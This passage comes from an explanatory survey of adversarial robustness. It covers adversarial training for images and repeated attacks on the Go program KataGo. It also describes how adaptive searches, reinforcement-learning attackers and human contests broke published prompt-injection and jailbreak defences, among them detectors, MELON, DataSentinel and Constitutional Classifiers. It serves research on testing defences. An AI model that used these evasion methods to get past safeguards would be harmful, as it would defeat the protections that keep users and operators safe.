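- $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the input, and $S$ is the set of changes she may make, such as up to ε per pixel.
- $L$ is the loss, as in PGD.

The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause by making an allowed change to an input, and the defender trains the model to minimise it. If this loss is small enough, no allowed change to that input can fool the model, whichever attack is used. In practice the defender trains on the highest-loss input that PGD finds, so the guarantee holds only to the extent that PGD comes close to the true maximum.

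### One training step

1. Take a batch of labelled images.
2. Run PGD on each image against the model as it currently is.
3. Replace each image with its attacked version, but keep the correct label.
4. Adjust the parameters slightly to lower the loss on the attacked versions.
5. Discard the attacked versions, because the next batch needs attacks against the new parameters.

In the two-feature model with weights (2, −1), the correct answer for the input (0.3, 0.2) is "yes". With ε = 0.15, PGD finds (0.15, 0.35), where the score $s$ is −0.05 and the answer is wrong. If the defender uses the common logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-s})$, and a learning rate of 1, one step of gradient descent adds the attacked input, multiplied by $1/(1+e^{s}) \approx 0.51$, to the weights. The new weights are (2.08, −0.82), and the model now gets the attacked input right, with a score of 0.02. To flip the answer, an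 attacker now has to change each feature by 0.158 instead of 0.133. A training step on the original input would have given weights of (2.12, −0.92), and the attack would still have narrowly succeeded.

A ten-step attack adds ten gradient calculations for every image in every batch, so training takes roughly eleven times as long. Mądry and colleagues found that networks need much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images.

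### Why it withstood the 2018 re-tests

Mądry and colleagues claimed 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and Athalye and colleagues measured 47% when they re-tested the defence in 2018. The trained network has an ordinary design, with no rounding, random numbers or long loops to block the gradient, so gradient attacks still work on it but find fewer adversarial examples. The attack used in training was nearly as strong as those testers used later. The highest losses that PGD found were much lower on this network than on one trained normally, as one would expect if training had removed adversarial examples instead of hiding them.

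Athalye and colleagues mention two limits. Researchers had found adversarial training difficult on a dataset as large as ImageNet, and a model trained only on changes with a per-pixel limit gains only limited robustness to changes measured in other ways. The two-feature model illustrates the second limit. After the training step above, an attacker who alters both features has to change each by 19% more. An attacker who alters only the first feature has to change it by 0.221 instead of 0.2, an increase of about 10%, which is roughly half the gain against the kind of change used in training.

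### Weak attacks in training

The formula gives no protection if the attack used in training misses the worst inputs. Training on the one-step attack by Goodfellow and colleagues uses only inputs at the corners of the allowed range. The training loss can fall because the network becomes robust, or because the loss surface bends so that the single step leads to a harmless input. In the second case, PGD may still find adversarial examples that the training attack missed.

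*Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified defences, uses this case to illustrate a wider cycle of attack and defence. Adversarial training stopped one-step attacks, attackers switched to multi-step ones, and defenders responded with defensive distillation, which attackers then broke. The paper argues that defences usually respond to specific attacks and rarely resist other kinds.

A different problem with precomputed attacks is that the model keeps changing after the defender makes them. Cascade adversarial training, one of the nine defences in the 2018 study, trains a first model and runs a multi-step attack on it. It adds the resulting images to the training data for a second model, which otherwise trains on one-step attacks to save time. The second model is therefore never trained on multi-step attacks aimed at itself. In the re-tests it did much worse than the network from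 Mądry and colleagues, even though its limit was about half as large. The two differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of precomputing.

A strong attack can also become weak during training if another part of the defence hides the gradient that the attack uses. This happened with thermometer encoding and k-Winners-Take-All.

### Robust accuracy on the leaderboard

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that runs a standard set of strong attacks, called AutoAttack, on image classifiers. On 2 April 2026 its CIFAR-10 ranking, for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, included these entries:

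| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best entry dated 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best entry dated 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Leader, dated 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Later attacks have lowered the original figure of 46% by only about two percentage points, which is rare for a defence from 2017. But even the leader fails on at least 26% of images after changes that people can hardly see, and no later entry had overtaken it by April 2026. Its training used 300 million synthetic images in addition to the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, the leader on RobustBench on 3 April 2026 had 75.22% ordinary accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy.

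The loss of ordinary accuracy appears to have shrunk from nearly eight points to about one. The one-point figure probably understates the loss, because the leader has a larger network and far more data than the undefended model. An undefended model with the same resources might do better than 94.78%.

*RobustBench* restricts which models may enter and invites outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, so that developers don't simply tune their defences to AutoAttack. The entries for MeanSparse, a component that developers add to a network after adversarial training, show why this is useful. Adding it to the current CIFAR-10 leader seemed to raise robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack using BPDA brought the figure down to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without MeanSparse. The same thing happened with another CIFAR-10 network and the CIFAR-100 leader.

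### Go and the ring attack

Designers of image defences can specify the changes a system should withstand. In most other settings nobody can list the possible attacks in advance, so defenders train a system on the attacks they know and hope it will also resist new ones. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this approach in the board game Go in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They expected Go to be a favourable case because the best programs play far better than any human, an attacker can make only legal moves, and playing well does not inherently conflict with resisting attacks.

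In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source program at the time, learned by playing against itself. Before each move it searches possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. The team estimated that the December 2023 version was already stronger than any human at 64 visits.

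In 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that beat KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, and then surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save. The adversary is otherwise a poor player and loses to human amateurs, who can defeat the attack by capturing the small group inside the ring first.

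The attacker in these experiments can query KataGo's network on any position but can't see its parameters or gradients. The researchers trained an adversary by having it play many games against a fixed copy of the network and learn only from its own moves. The copy began with very little search, and they gave it more whenever the adversary won often enough.

### Training on known attack positions

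KataGo's developer, David Wu, applied the first defence. From December 2022, 0.08% of the games KataGo played against itself began from hand-written positions based on the ring attack. Wu added more positions as online players found them, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary.

Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the December 2023 network. One used another ring attack and won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. They started a second from an early, weaker version of the original adversary to encourage variety, and it won 91% at 512 visits with a new attack. This adversary lures KataGo into needlessly giving away two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the move, and a group that the adversary had seemed to lose survives. KataGo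 had trained under this rule, and its inputs mark the moves that the rule forbids.

Wu added positions from both attacks to the training data in February 2024. By May, the new ring attack's success rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the "gift" attack's from 91% to 0%. Tseng and colleagues trained one more adversary, which builds a larger, longer ring. It won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536 visits.

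Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, reproduced several attacks by hand after studying the game records. He needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits with the first of these ring attacks. He succeeded on his third attempt with the larger ring, at 4,096 visits. He managed the gift attack only when KataGo did almost no searching.

### Nine rounds of attack and retraining

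For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training the network and training its adversary for nine rounds. In each round, they first retrained the network, with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. Once the network's win rate stopped rising, they froze it and trained the adversary to beat the new version.

At 256 visits, each network soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training on, but rarely reached 100%. It also usually beat all the earlier adversaries, probably because its training data included games from every previous round. But the ninth adversary, which no network had trained on, won 59% of games against the final network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536 visits.

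The researchers also trained two adversaries without access to any of the networks from the intermediate rounds, as an outsider would have to. They beat the final network, which used 512 visits, in 81% and 91% of games. Both had learned new versions of the ring attack. Their advantage in search, 600 visits against 512, doesn't explain the result, because they and the gift adversary still won 13% to 29% of games without searching at all.

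The retraining made the network slightly worse at normal Go. At 4,096 visits each, the original network won 66% of games against the final one, which was still far better than any human.

### A different network architecture

KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, which might fail for large rings. Other Go programs also lost to the ring attack, and most of them were probably built in a similar way.

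Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program from scratch using a vision transformer, a kind of network that can relate distant parts of an image directly. They estimated that the program reached the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, which had never played this program, won 2.5% of games when the program used 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% when the program used 65,536 visits.

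In one position the researchers built on an 11-by-11 board, Black was winning, but at 512 visits the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they changed one stone so that the ring was no longer closed, its estimate for White fell to 1.7%, which was correct. At 2,048 visits, it also got the original position roughly right.

These results rule out convolution as the sole cause, though a much deeper transformer might still do better. Tseng and colleagues cite ResTNet, another team's hybrid of convolutional and transformer designs, which was more robust than a similar convolutional network but still vulnerable. They suspect the training method, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never meet an opponent who builds such positions on purpose. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead, but did not test this.

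### What the attacks cost

The table gives the main results. The last column compares the computing power used to train each adversary with the total used to train the network. The adversary's figure includes the training of any earlier adversary it started from.

| Network | Attack | Adversary's win rate | Cost of the adversary relative to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | Original ring | 97% at 4,096 visits; 72% at 10 million | 10% |
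| December 2023 | Gift | 91% at 512 | 6% |
| December 2023 | New ring | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| After nine rounds | First outside adversary | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Second outside adversary | 91% at 512; 5% at 4,096 | 9% |
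| Transformer | Ring | 78% at 65,536 | 467% |

The transformer is the exception because its own training was short, at 563 GPU-days (days of work on one Nvidia V100 processor). The attack on it started from the original adversary, whose training had already used about four times as much compute as the transformer's. The attack then took another 409 GPU-days of training.

These percentages understate how much compute attacks take relative to defence, because most of the networks' compute went into learning to play Go well. Over the nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues used 282 GPU-days to retrain the network and 5,114 to train the adversaries, 18 times as much. Finding the next attack therefore took far more compute than repairing a known one. A defender who wants to find attacks before her opponents do needs enough compute for both.

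### Whether each repair leaves the flaw in place

One explanation is that each round corrects the network's play in positions like those it has seen without correcting the general mistake. All nine adversaries used ring attacks, which differed mainly in the size and position of the ring and in the shape of the group inside. A human who knows how to beat one of these attacks can almost certainly beat them all, but the networks had to learn each variation separately. The gift attack doesn't involve a ring, so even perfect play against rings would have left KataGo with at least one other flaw.

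Some resistance did carry over to new attacks, so the explanation is too strong if it means that nothing did. The nine-round network lost only 5% of its games to a ring attack it had never trained on, while the same attack beat the December 2023 network in 65% of games at 4,096 visits. Resistance to this attack rose steadily over the first four rounds and then stopped improving. The ninth adversary's attack also worked against the December 2023 network, which it had never played, winning 36% of games at 4,096 visits. Repeated rounds seem to have protected the network against a wider range of rings than the hand-written positions did, but not against all of them.

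The defences also made attacks weaker, especially when the network searched for longer. The original adversary still won 72% of games at 10 million visits, but the two outside adversaries won 4% and 5% at 4,096, and the gift attack became much less effective above 1,024. The new ring attack on the December 2023 network formed almost the same shape every time, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that training had left the attack fewer ways to win.

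When the network used less search, the defence did not make attacks harder to find. The first outside adversary won more than 60% of games at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days of training, and it learned to exploit the defended network sooner than the original adversary had learned to exploit the undefended one. The compute used to train successive adversaries ranged from 238 to 1,195 GPU-days per round, with no clear upward trend. But the researchers often stopped training because of their budget, so these figures are weak evidence of how hard the later networks were to beat.

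It is also unclear whether the outside adversaries had reached their limit. The original adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found an attack that worked even against extensive search. The ninth adversary's 42% win rate at 65,536 visits shows that the final network was still vulnerable with that much search, though neither outside adversary found a way to exploit it.

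Tseng and colleagues think a defender might eventually succeed by training on enough different attacks, if someone finds a more efficient way to produce them. Nine rounds can't rule this out. But the system stopped improving against the unfamiliar ring attack after the fourth round, so more rounds of the same kind may not be enough.

### Repeated rounds outside Go

*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) applied the idea to a simulated self-driving car on a 60-metre route and a simulated humanoid walking three metres. AI coding agents wrote and revised the attacks and defences as programs over eight generations, with five attackers and one defender in each. Some defences adapted successfully, but some attacks still worked. In the fifth and sixth generations of the humanoid experiment, the attackers began to target the new defence, which a fixed set of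 old attacks could not have done. Each experiment was run only once, so the timing of that shift may be due to chance.

*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, argues that after a detector is retrained on known injections, the attacker can run the same automated search against it again. For jailbreaks, *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trained a language model and an attacker against each other, and the success rate of one adaptive attack fell from 45.0% to 7.2%.

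## Twelve language-model defences under stronger search

Attackers of language models have no tool as dependable as PGD. A gradient attack can change every pixel of an image very slightly and still produce an image. Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and nothing lies halfway between two tokens. Even if the gradient points in a useful direction, the attacker has to pick a real token, and the nearest one may have a quite different effect. She can't try every combination either. *TrapSuffix* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that one Llama 3 model chooses from more than 100,000 tokens, so there are over $10^{100}$ possible strings of 20 tokens.

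Progress is also hard to measure. Many jailbreak attacks maximise the probability that the model begins its answer by agreeing to help. *Learning to Inject* (2026) notes that this objective suits prompt injection poorly, because the attacker usually needs the model to call the right tool, such as its email function, with the right details.

Many defences looked strong because they had been tested with weak automated attacks, and human attackers showed this before better programs did. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) had people attack, over several turns of conversation, defences that had reported single-digit success rates for automated attacks. The people succeeded on more than 70% of 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. They also recovered hazardous biological knowledge from models that developers had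 trained to forget it. The published dataset contains 537 successful jailbreaks with 2,912 prompts, an average of about 5.4 each.

A successful attack over a conversation doesn't refute a defence that claimed only to withstand single messages, but such a claim is of little use for a chatbot. The study switched from automated to human attackers and from single messages to conversations at the same time, so the headline figure doesn't show which change mattered more.

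In *The Attacker Moves Second*, first published in October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues also tried to strengthen the automated attacks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked twelve published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve.

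### Propose, score, select, update

All their attacks repeat the same four steps:

1. Propose one or more candidate texts.
2. Score each one, usually by running it against the defended system.
3. Select the most promising.
4. Update whatever produces the candidates, and start again.

The gradient version, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, uses the gradient to choose candidate replacements for individual tokens and keeps those that lower the loss. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based methods brittle for text and used this one against only one defence.

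In the reinforcement-learning version, a second language model writes the attacks. It receives the methods section of the paper that introduced the defence. Each session has five rounds. In each round, the model submits an attack, receives the system's response and a score, and uses both to write the next one. The session's result is the best of the five scores. After 32 sessions on the same case, the training algorithm adjusts the attacking model to make texts like those from the better sessions more likely.

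The evolutionary search improves a pool of candidate attacks without changing the models it uses. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, reads earlier attempts with their results and writes new versions. Because success or failure alone gives the search little information, a separate critic model also rates each candidate from 1 to 10. The pool keeps the best candidate for each combination of length and novelty, which stops the search from settling on one idea too early. The search had up to 800 queries per case but usually stopped improving after 100 to 200.

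People can carry out the same loop by hand, and the researchers ran a contest in which they did.

### What the search found

Some defences change the prompt, and others retrain the model, add a detector or rely on a secret. Nasr and colleagues tested most of them on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an AI assistant handles emails, calendars and messages, some of which contain injections. The simulation checks whether the assistant did what the attacker wanted. The search ran on 80 cases. In the table, "static attack" means a fixed injection template that comes with AgentDojo.

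| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Static attack | Search | Search, on GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

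The first three columns of figures are for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The static attack never worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so the undefended model would have had a perfect score on a static test. The search, however, succeeded against it in three cases out of four.

The comparison in this table is rough because the Protect AI row leaves out some cases. The study's other figures can't be compared across defences because they come from different benchmarks, models and attacks.

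### Defences that change the prompt

Spotlighting marks outside text to distinguish it from the user's instructions. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Both depend on the model following the defender's words over the attacker's, which nothing enforces. When Nasr and colleagues added the two defences to Meta SecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections, the static attack succeeded 1% of the time against Spotlighting and 4% against Prompt Sandwiching, while the search succeeded 99% of the time against each.

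They conclude that prompting adds no robustness to the undefended model. This fits three of their four base models, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting reduced the search's success rate from 75% to 47%, a large drop even for 80 cases. The researchers didn't test whether a bigger budget, such as several parallel runs per case, would bring success rates on GPT-5 Mini up to those on the other models, but they expect it would, and they may be right.

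The third prompting defence, RPO, adds optimised text to the prompt to prevent jailbreaks. It was the only defence the researchers attacked with gradients, and they also used reinforcement learning against it.

### Defences that retrain the model

StruQ trains a model to treat text between reserved markers as data, not instructions. Meta SecAlign trains a model on example injections, rewarding it for answering the user and ignoring the injected request. Circuit Breakers defends against jailbreaks by training the model so that its internal processing breaks down when it starts to produce something harmful.

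In Meta SecAlign's published results, static attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 2% of the time, but the search succeeded 96% of the time. The reinforcement-learning attack reached 100% against Circuit Breakers on HarmBench and also beat StruQ. Nasr and colleagues think these defences repeat a mistake of early adversarial training for images, which also relied on precomputed or weak attacks. Training did help Meta SecAlign a little. The search typically needed 37 queries to succeed against it, compared with 14 for Llama 3.3 70B, the model it is built on.

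Adding stronger attacks to the training data doesn't necessarily help. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, used reinforcement learning to generate injections against a small model, Qwen3-4B, and added them to its training data. Success rates fell for the kinds of attack in that data, but rose from 25.7% to 30.7% for one kind that wasn't in it. The generated attacks had clustered around two templates, because an attacker rewarded only for success keeps repeating the first attack that works. KataGo's defenders had a similar problem when all nine of their adversaries used ring attacks.

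### Detectors

The detectors Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models trained to tell harmless text from known attacks. The fourth detector, Model Armor, is a Google product whose design is secret. The search received each detector's verdict and confidence score as feedback. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the base model, the search succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of the detectors and 71% of the time against PIGuard. Contestants in the human trial produced another 123 successful injections under its strictest setting.

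The successful texts often look like ordinary office messages. A detector that sees such a message without its context can't flag it unless it also flags many harmless ones. The table shows how much these false alarms already disrupt normal work. PIGuard stopped every static attack, but with it the assistant completed only 39% of its normal tasks, compared with 74% without a detector. PromptGuard had little effect on either normal work or the static attack. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the more resistant detectors would keep their advantage if someone tuned them to raise an acceptable number of false alarms.

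Stacking detectors didn't solve the problem. The researchers still consider detectors worth using as one part of a defence because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

### Defences that rely on a secret

DataSentinel gives a separate model a secret word to repeat, followed by the suspicious text. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has presumably hijacked it, so DataSentinel rejects the text. Its developers trained it against simulated adaptive attackers and reported almost no missed attacks.

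The defence can miss a text that leaves the secret word alone but still changes the task. Nasr and colleagues had the attacking model try to turn a request to judge the mood of a text into a request to detect spam, and the other way round. The defended system then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy in both directions, about as well as an undefended one. The attack made no progress early in training, when the detector refused everything. Midway through, it found a few texts that partly worked, and then improved quickly.

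MELON runs the assistant twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise the same material. If both runs make the same tool call, the call probably came from the material rather than the user, so MELON raises an alarm. An injection gets through if it triggers the harmful call in the first run only. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search found such injections in 76% of cases without any information about how MELON worked. When the researchers gave it full details of the design, it succeeded in 95%.

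### The contest

More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes across 40 challenges. Each challenge combined a task for the assistant with a task for the attacker, and contestants didn't know whether a defence was in place. They submitted one text at a time and watched the assistant's reasoning and tool calls. A success earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens used, and the shortest successful text in each challenge won an extra $200, so contestants had a reason to keep looking for new methods after their first success.

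Nasr and colleagues report that contestants beat every challenge, though often only a tiny share of submissions succeeded. In the MELON challenge, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode when it was undefended, and 0.4% succeeded when it had the defence. At 0.4%, an attacker making 500 independent attempts would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. The published rate is 0.0% for a few combinations of model and defence, which means that at most one in 2,000 submissions succeeded against each of them.

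These rates shouldn't be used to rank defences. With PromptGuard in place, 23.8% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded, compared with 9.3% without it. A detector is unlikely to make a model easier to attack. It is more likely that different people attempted the two versions, or that the same people had learnt from one before trying the other.

The contest and the search overlapped on 29 combinations of scenario, model and defence. The search succeeded on 69% of them with 800 queries each, while the contestants collectively succeeded on all 29. The comparison favours the contestants, since up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search had one run. Of the three contestants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the search. So a skilled individual and the search were about equally good, and the contestants' perfect collective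 score was partly due to their number. The collective score is more relevant to a company whose product has thousands of users.

### When the judge is wrong

AgentDojo can check whether an assistant sent a particular email. Deciding whether a chatbot's answer is harmful takes judgement, and researchers usually leave it to another language model. Adversarial examples can fool that model too, so a search may find texts that lead it to label a harmless answer as harmful.

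Even a judge with a low error rate becomes unreliable when an attacker makes many attempts and keeps the best. Suppose a judge wrongly labels 2% of harmless answers as harmful, and its errors are independent. After 100 attempts at one request, there is an 87% chance that it will have reported at least one successful attack, even if the defence never failed.

Nasr and colleagues' own attack exploited a flawed score in the StruQ experiment. The attacker could choose which words the model should produce, and it learnt to repeat a string many times, which makes a language model likely to echo it. This raised the score but showed little about the defence. Against Circuit Breakers, the attack's score came partly from HarmBench's classifier, so the 100% in that test needs more checking than the AgentDojo figures. The researchers recommend using scores that stay close to real success and reading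 what the attack produces. Automatic checks can also fail in simulated workplaces. During the contest, human judges decided appeals from people who thought the simulation had marked their attack wrongly.

### Objections

Nasr and colleagues think a defence should be tested against attackers with large resources, but the search didn't need large resources to break defences on AgentDojo. When it succeeded, its first success typically came after 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. It is harder to judge how many resources the reinforcement-learning attacks need, because the attacker has to train a model.

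The objection about feedback is stronger, because someone who hides an injection in an email doesn't normally see the detector's confidence score or watch the assistant reason. The researchers reply that the contestants succeeded with limited information about the target, and that the attack on MELON had a 76% success rate without knowledge of its design. But the contestants could watch every tool call. An attacker who can install the same assistant and detector at home gets all this feedback, but one who is attacking a private system may not. The published rates are probably too high for attacks on private systems.

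Many defenders would be satisfied with stopping casual attackers, and the study accepts that detectors are useful for this. It objects to developers reporting near-zero attack success rates on small public benchmarks as evidence of security. The results don't contradict a developer who claims only to block well-known attack templates, though she would still have to explain the lost tasks.

The choice of defences also limits the conclusion. The researchers picked twelve to cover a range of techniques. They left out systems that plan all their actions before reading any outside text, because an injection can't affect such a plan in most of the chosen test cases. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing defences like these, which work outside the model.

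### Re-tests in 2026

Some of the follow-up work came from people who had built the defences. Chawin Sitawarin co-wrote both StruQ and *The Attacker Moves Second*. Jinyuan Jia, one of DataSentinel's developers, also co-wrote *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026), which trains an attacking model that has access only to the defended system's outputs.

Against the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign, fixed templates succeeded 4% to 7% of the time, averaged over 13 sets of tasks. Ordinary reinforcement learning managed 5%, so a tester who relied on it would have cleared the defence. Yin and colleagues looked into why it had failed. The algorithm has the attacker write a group of $K$ texts for each case and compares each text's reward $r_i$, 1 for success and 0 for failure, with the group's average $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

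$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

A positive $A_i$ makes similar texts more likely. If all the texts in a group fail, every $A_i$ is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that group. When the attacker finds a rare success, it tends to produce close copies of that text instead of exploring.

*PISmith* changes two things. It rewards variety whenever the attacker's texts become too similar, and rewards it more strongly while successes are rare. It also multiplies $A_i$ for successful texts by

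$$\gamma = 1 + 4\cdot\frac{0.5-\bar r}{0.5}$$

as long as fewer than half the group succeed. With one success among 15 texts, $\bar r$ is about 0.067 and $\sigma$ about 0.249, so the successful text has an $A_i$ of 3.7. The multiplier is about 4.5, which raises this to 16.7. With both changes, the success rate per attempt rose from 5% to 87%, and at least one of ten attempts worked in practically every case. The attacker had trained on only 100 examples from one of the 13 sets. In total, the attack used 32,000 queries, while the search methods it outperformed used between 74,460 and 194,140.

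Yin and colleagues also tested defences added to Qwen3-4B. A single attack attempt succeeded 92% of the time with no defence, 91% with Prompt Sandwiching, 89% with PromptGuard and 82% with PIGuard. DataSentinel lowered the rate to 52%, but the model's score on normal tasks fell from 0.74 to 0.55. No defence they tested both resisted the attack and left normal work intact. A language model judged whether each attempt succeeded and was instructed to accept an answer that followed the main intent of the injection, so some of the rates may slightly overstate the attacker's success.

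On AgentDojo, *PISmith* succeeded in 24% of single attempts against GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model that had looked relatively resistant. After the researchers trained the attacker on a wider range of tasks, it succeeded in 52%.

A re-test of seven of the twelve defences by He and colleagues found a smaller gap between static and adaptive attacks. For each defence, they compared the most successful attack of each type. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the adaptive rate was 11.5 percentage points higher. The static figures come from 420 cases and the adaptive ones from 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so the selection may explain part of even this smaller gap.

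On the other hand, the attacks may have been weaker than the originals, or the small models may not have been capable enough to carry out the attacker's task. The evolutionary search that succeeded in every case against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro had success rates of only 40% and 35% on the small models in *Learning to Inject*. Yin and colleagues add that the original study didn't fully disclose the details or code of its reinforcement-learning attack, so others can't reproduce that attack exactly.

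*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups in more than 20,000 attacks, using an AI-driven attacker that revised its methods over hundreds of rounds. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked its secrets. The only one that held used ordinary program code to check each answer before the user saw it, and it had no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This success may not carry over to other tasks, because looking for a secret in an answer is a much narrower job than recognising every harmful action an assistant might take.

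He and colleagues propose a defence called RETA, which trains a model to reason before each action about whether the action follows from the user's request. They report that none of six adaptive attacks succeeded more than 10% of the time. This evidence comes from their own test, as did the evidence for most of the twelve defences when those defences were new.

### TrapSuffix

The same is true of TrapSuffix, which Du and colleagues published in February 2026. It targets jailbreaks that add a string of tokens, a suffix, to a harmful question. Attackers usually search for a suffix that lowers a loss $\ell$, which is small when the model is likely to give the harmful answer. The defender picks some trap tokens and compares a random suffix $S$ with a version $S'$ that contains a trap. Leaving out averages and weights, she retrains the model to make this sum small:

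$$\max\big(0,\ \ell(S') - \ell(S) + \gamma\big) + \big(\ell_{\text{safe}} - \ell(S')\big)$$

Here $\gamma$ is a fixed margin and $\ell_{\text{safe}}$ is a reference level of the loss. The first part makes the trap look better to the attacker than the random suffix by at least $\gamma$. The second keeps the trap's loss high enough to be harmless. For example, if the random suffix has a loss of 6, the trap has a loss of 5, and the model gives harmful answers only below 1, the search moves to the trap and gets stuck there. The training is also meant to ensure that any successful suffix contains recognisable trap tokens, so the defender can trace it.

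Du and colleagues report an average attack success rate below 0.01% and say they could trace 87.9% of attacks. They also say the defence holds when the attacker knows the trap suffixes. Supporting a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 independent failed attacks in a row.

There are reasons to wait for an outside test of TrapSuffix. It deliberately makes the attacker's loss surface rougher, as k-Winners-Take-All did for images. The averaging attack that broke k-Winners-Take-All doesn't transfer directly to text, but an attacker can optimise a different objective instead. The evolutionary search doesn't need this loss, because it scores the system's actual responses. The threat model also covers only suffixes, so even if the claim is correct, it doesn't show that the defence works against people who get a model to comply over several messages, as Li and colleagues' attackers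 did.

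## Safeguards on deployed models, repaired and attacked again

Most of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked were research designs, and few people had tried to repair them after a successful attack. A company with a product on the market can keep repairing its defences. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has published results from two generations of one safeguard against jailbreaks, in enough detail to judge what the repairs achieved.

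### Constitutional Classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get a model to give detailed answers to the vast majority of forbidden questions in a field. They were concerned with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They argue that an occasional answer is of little use to an amateur trying to build such a weapon, who needs help with many steps and can't tell a right answer from a wrong one.

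The safeguard consists of two classifiers, both retrained language models. The input classifier reads the user's message, and the output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it. To train them, the researchers wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. It permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, and forbids helping someone purify restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training then wrote questions and answers for each kind. The researchers had these translated, paraphrased and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, and added harmless conversations so that the classifiers wouldn't learn to block everything. If a new danger appears, they can change the constitution and generate new data.

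The output classifier has to decide before it has seen the whole answer. After each token $t$ it produces a raw score $z_t$, which the function $\sigma$ turns into a probability, and the system cuts the answer off once the probability passes a threshold. In training, the classifier learns to predict whether the complete answer will be harmful, using

$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega\,\max_{\tau \le t}\,\sigma(z_\tau)$$

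The first term uses the probability at the current token, and the second uses the highest probability so far. Suppose the probabilities for three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and the threshold is 0.6. The system stops the answer at the second token regardless of the low value that follows, so the second term matches how the system works in use. Training on the second term alone is unstable because only one token at a time contributes to the gradient. Sharma and colleagues therefore start with $\omega = 0$ and gradually raise it to 1.

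### Two months of paid attacks

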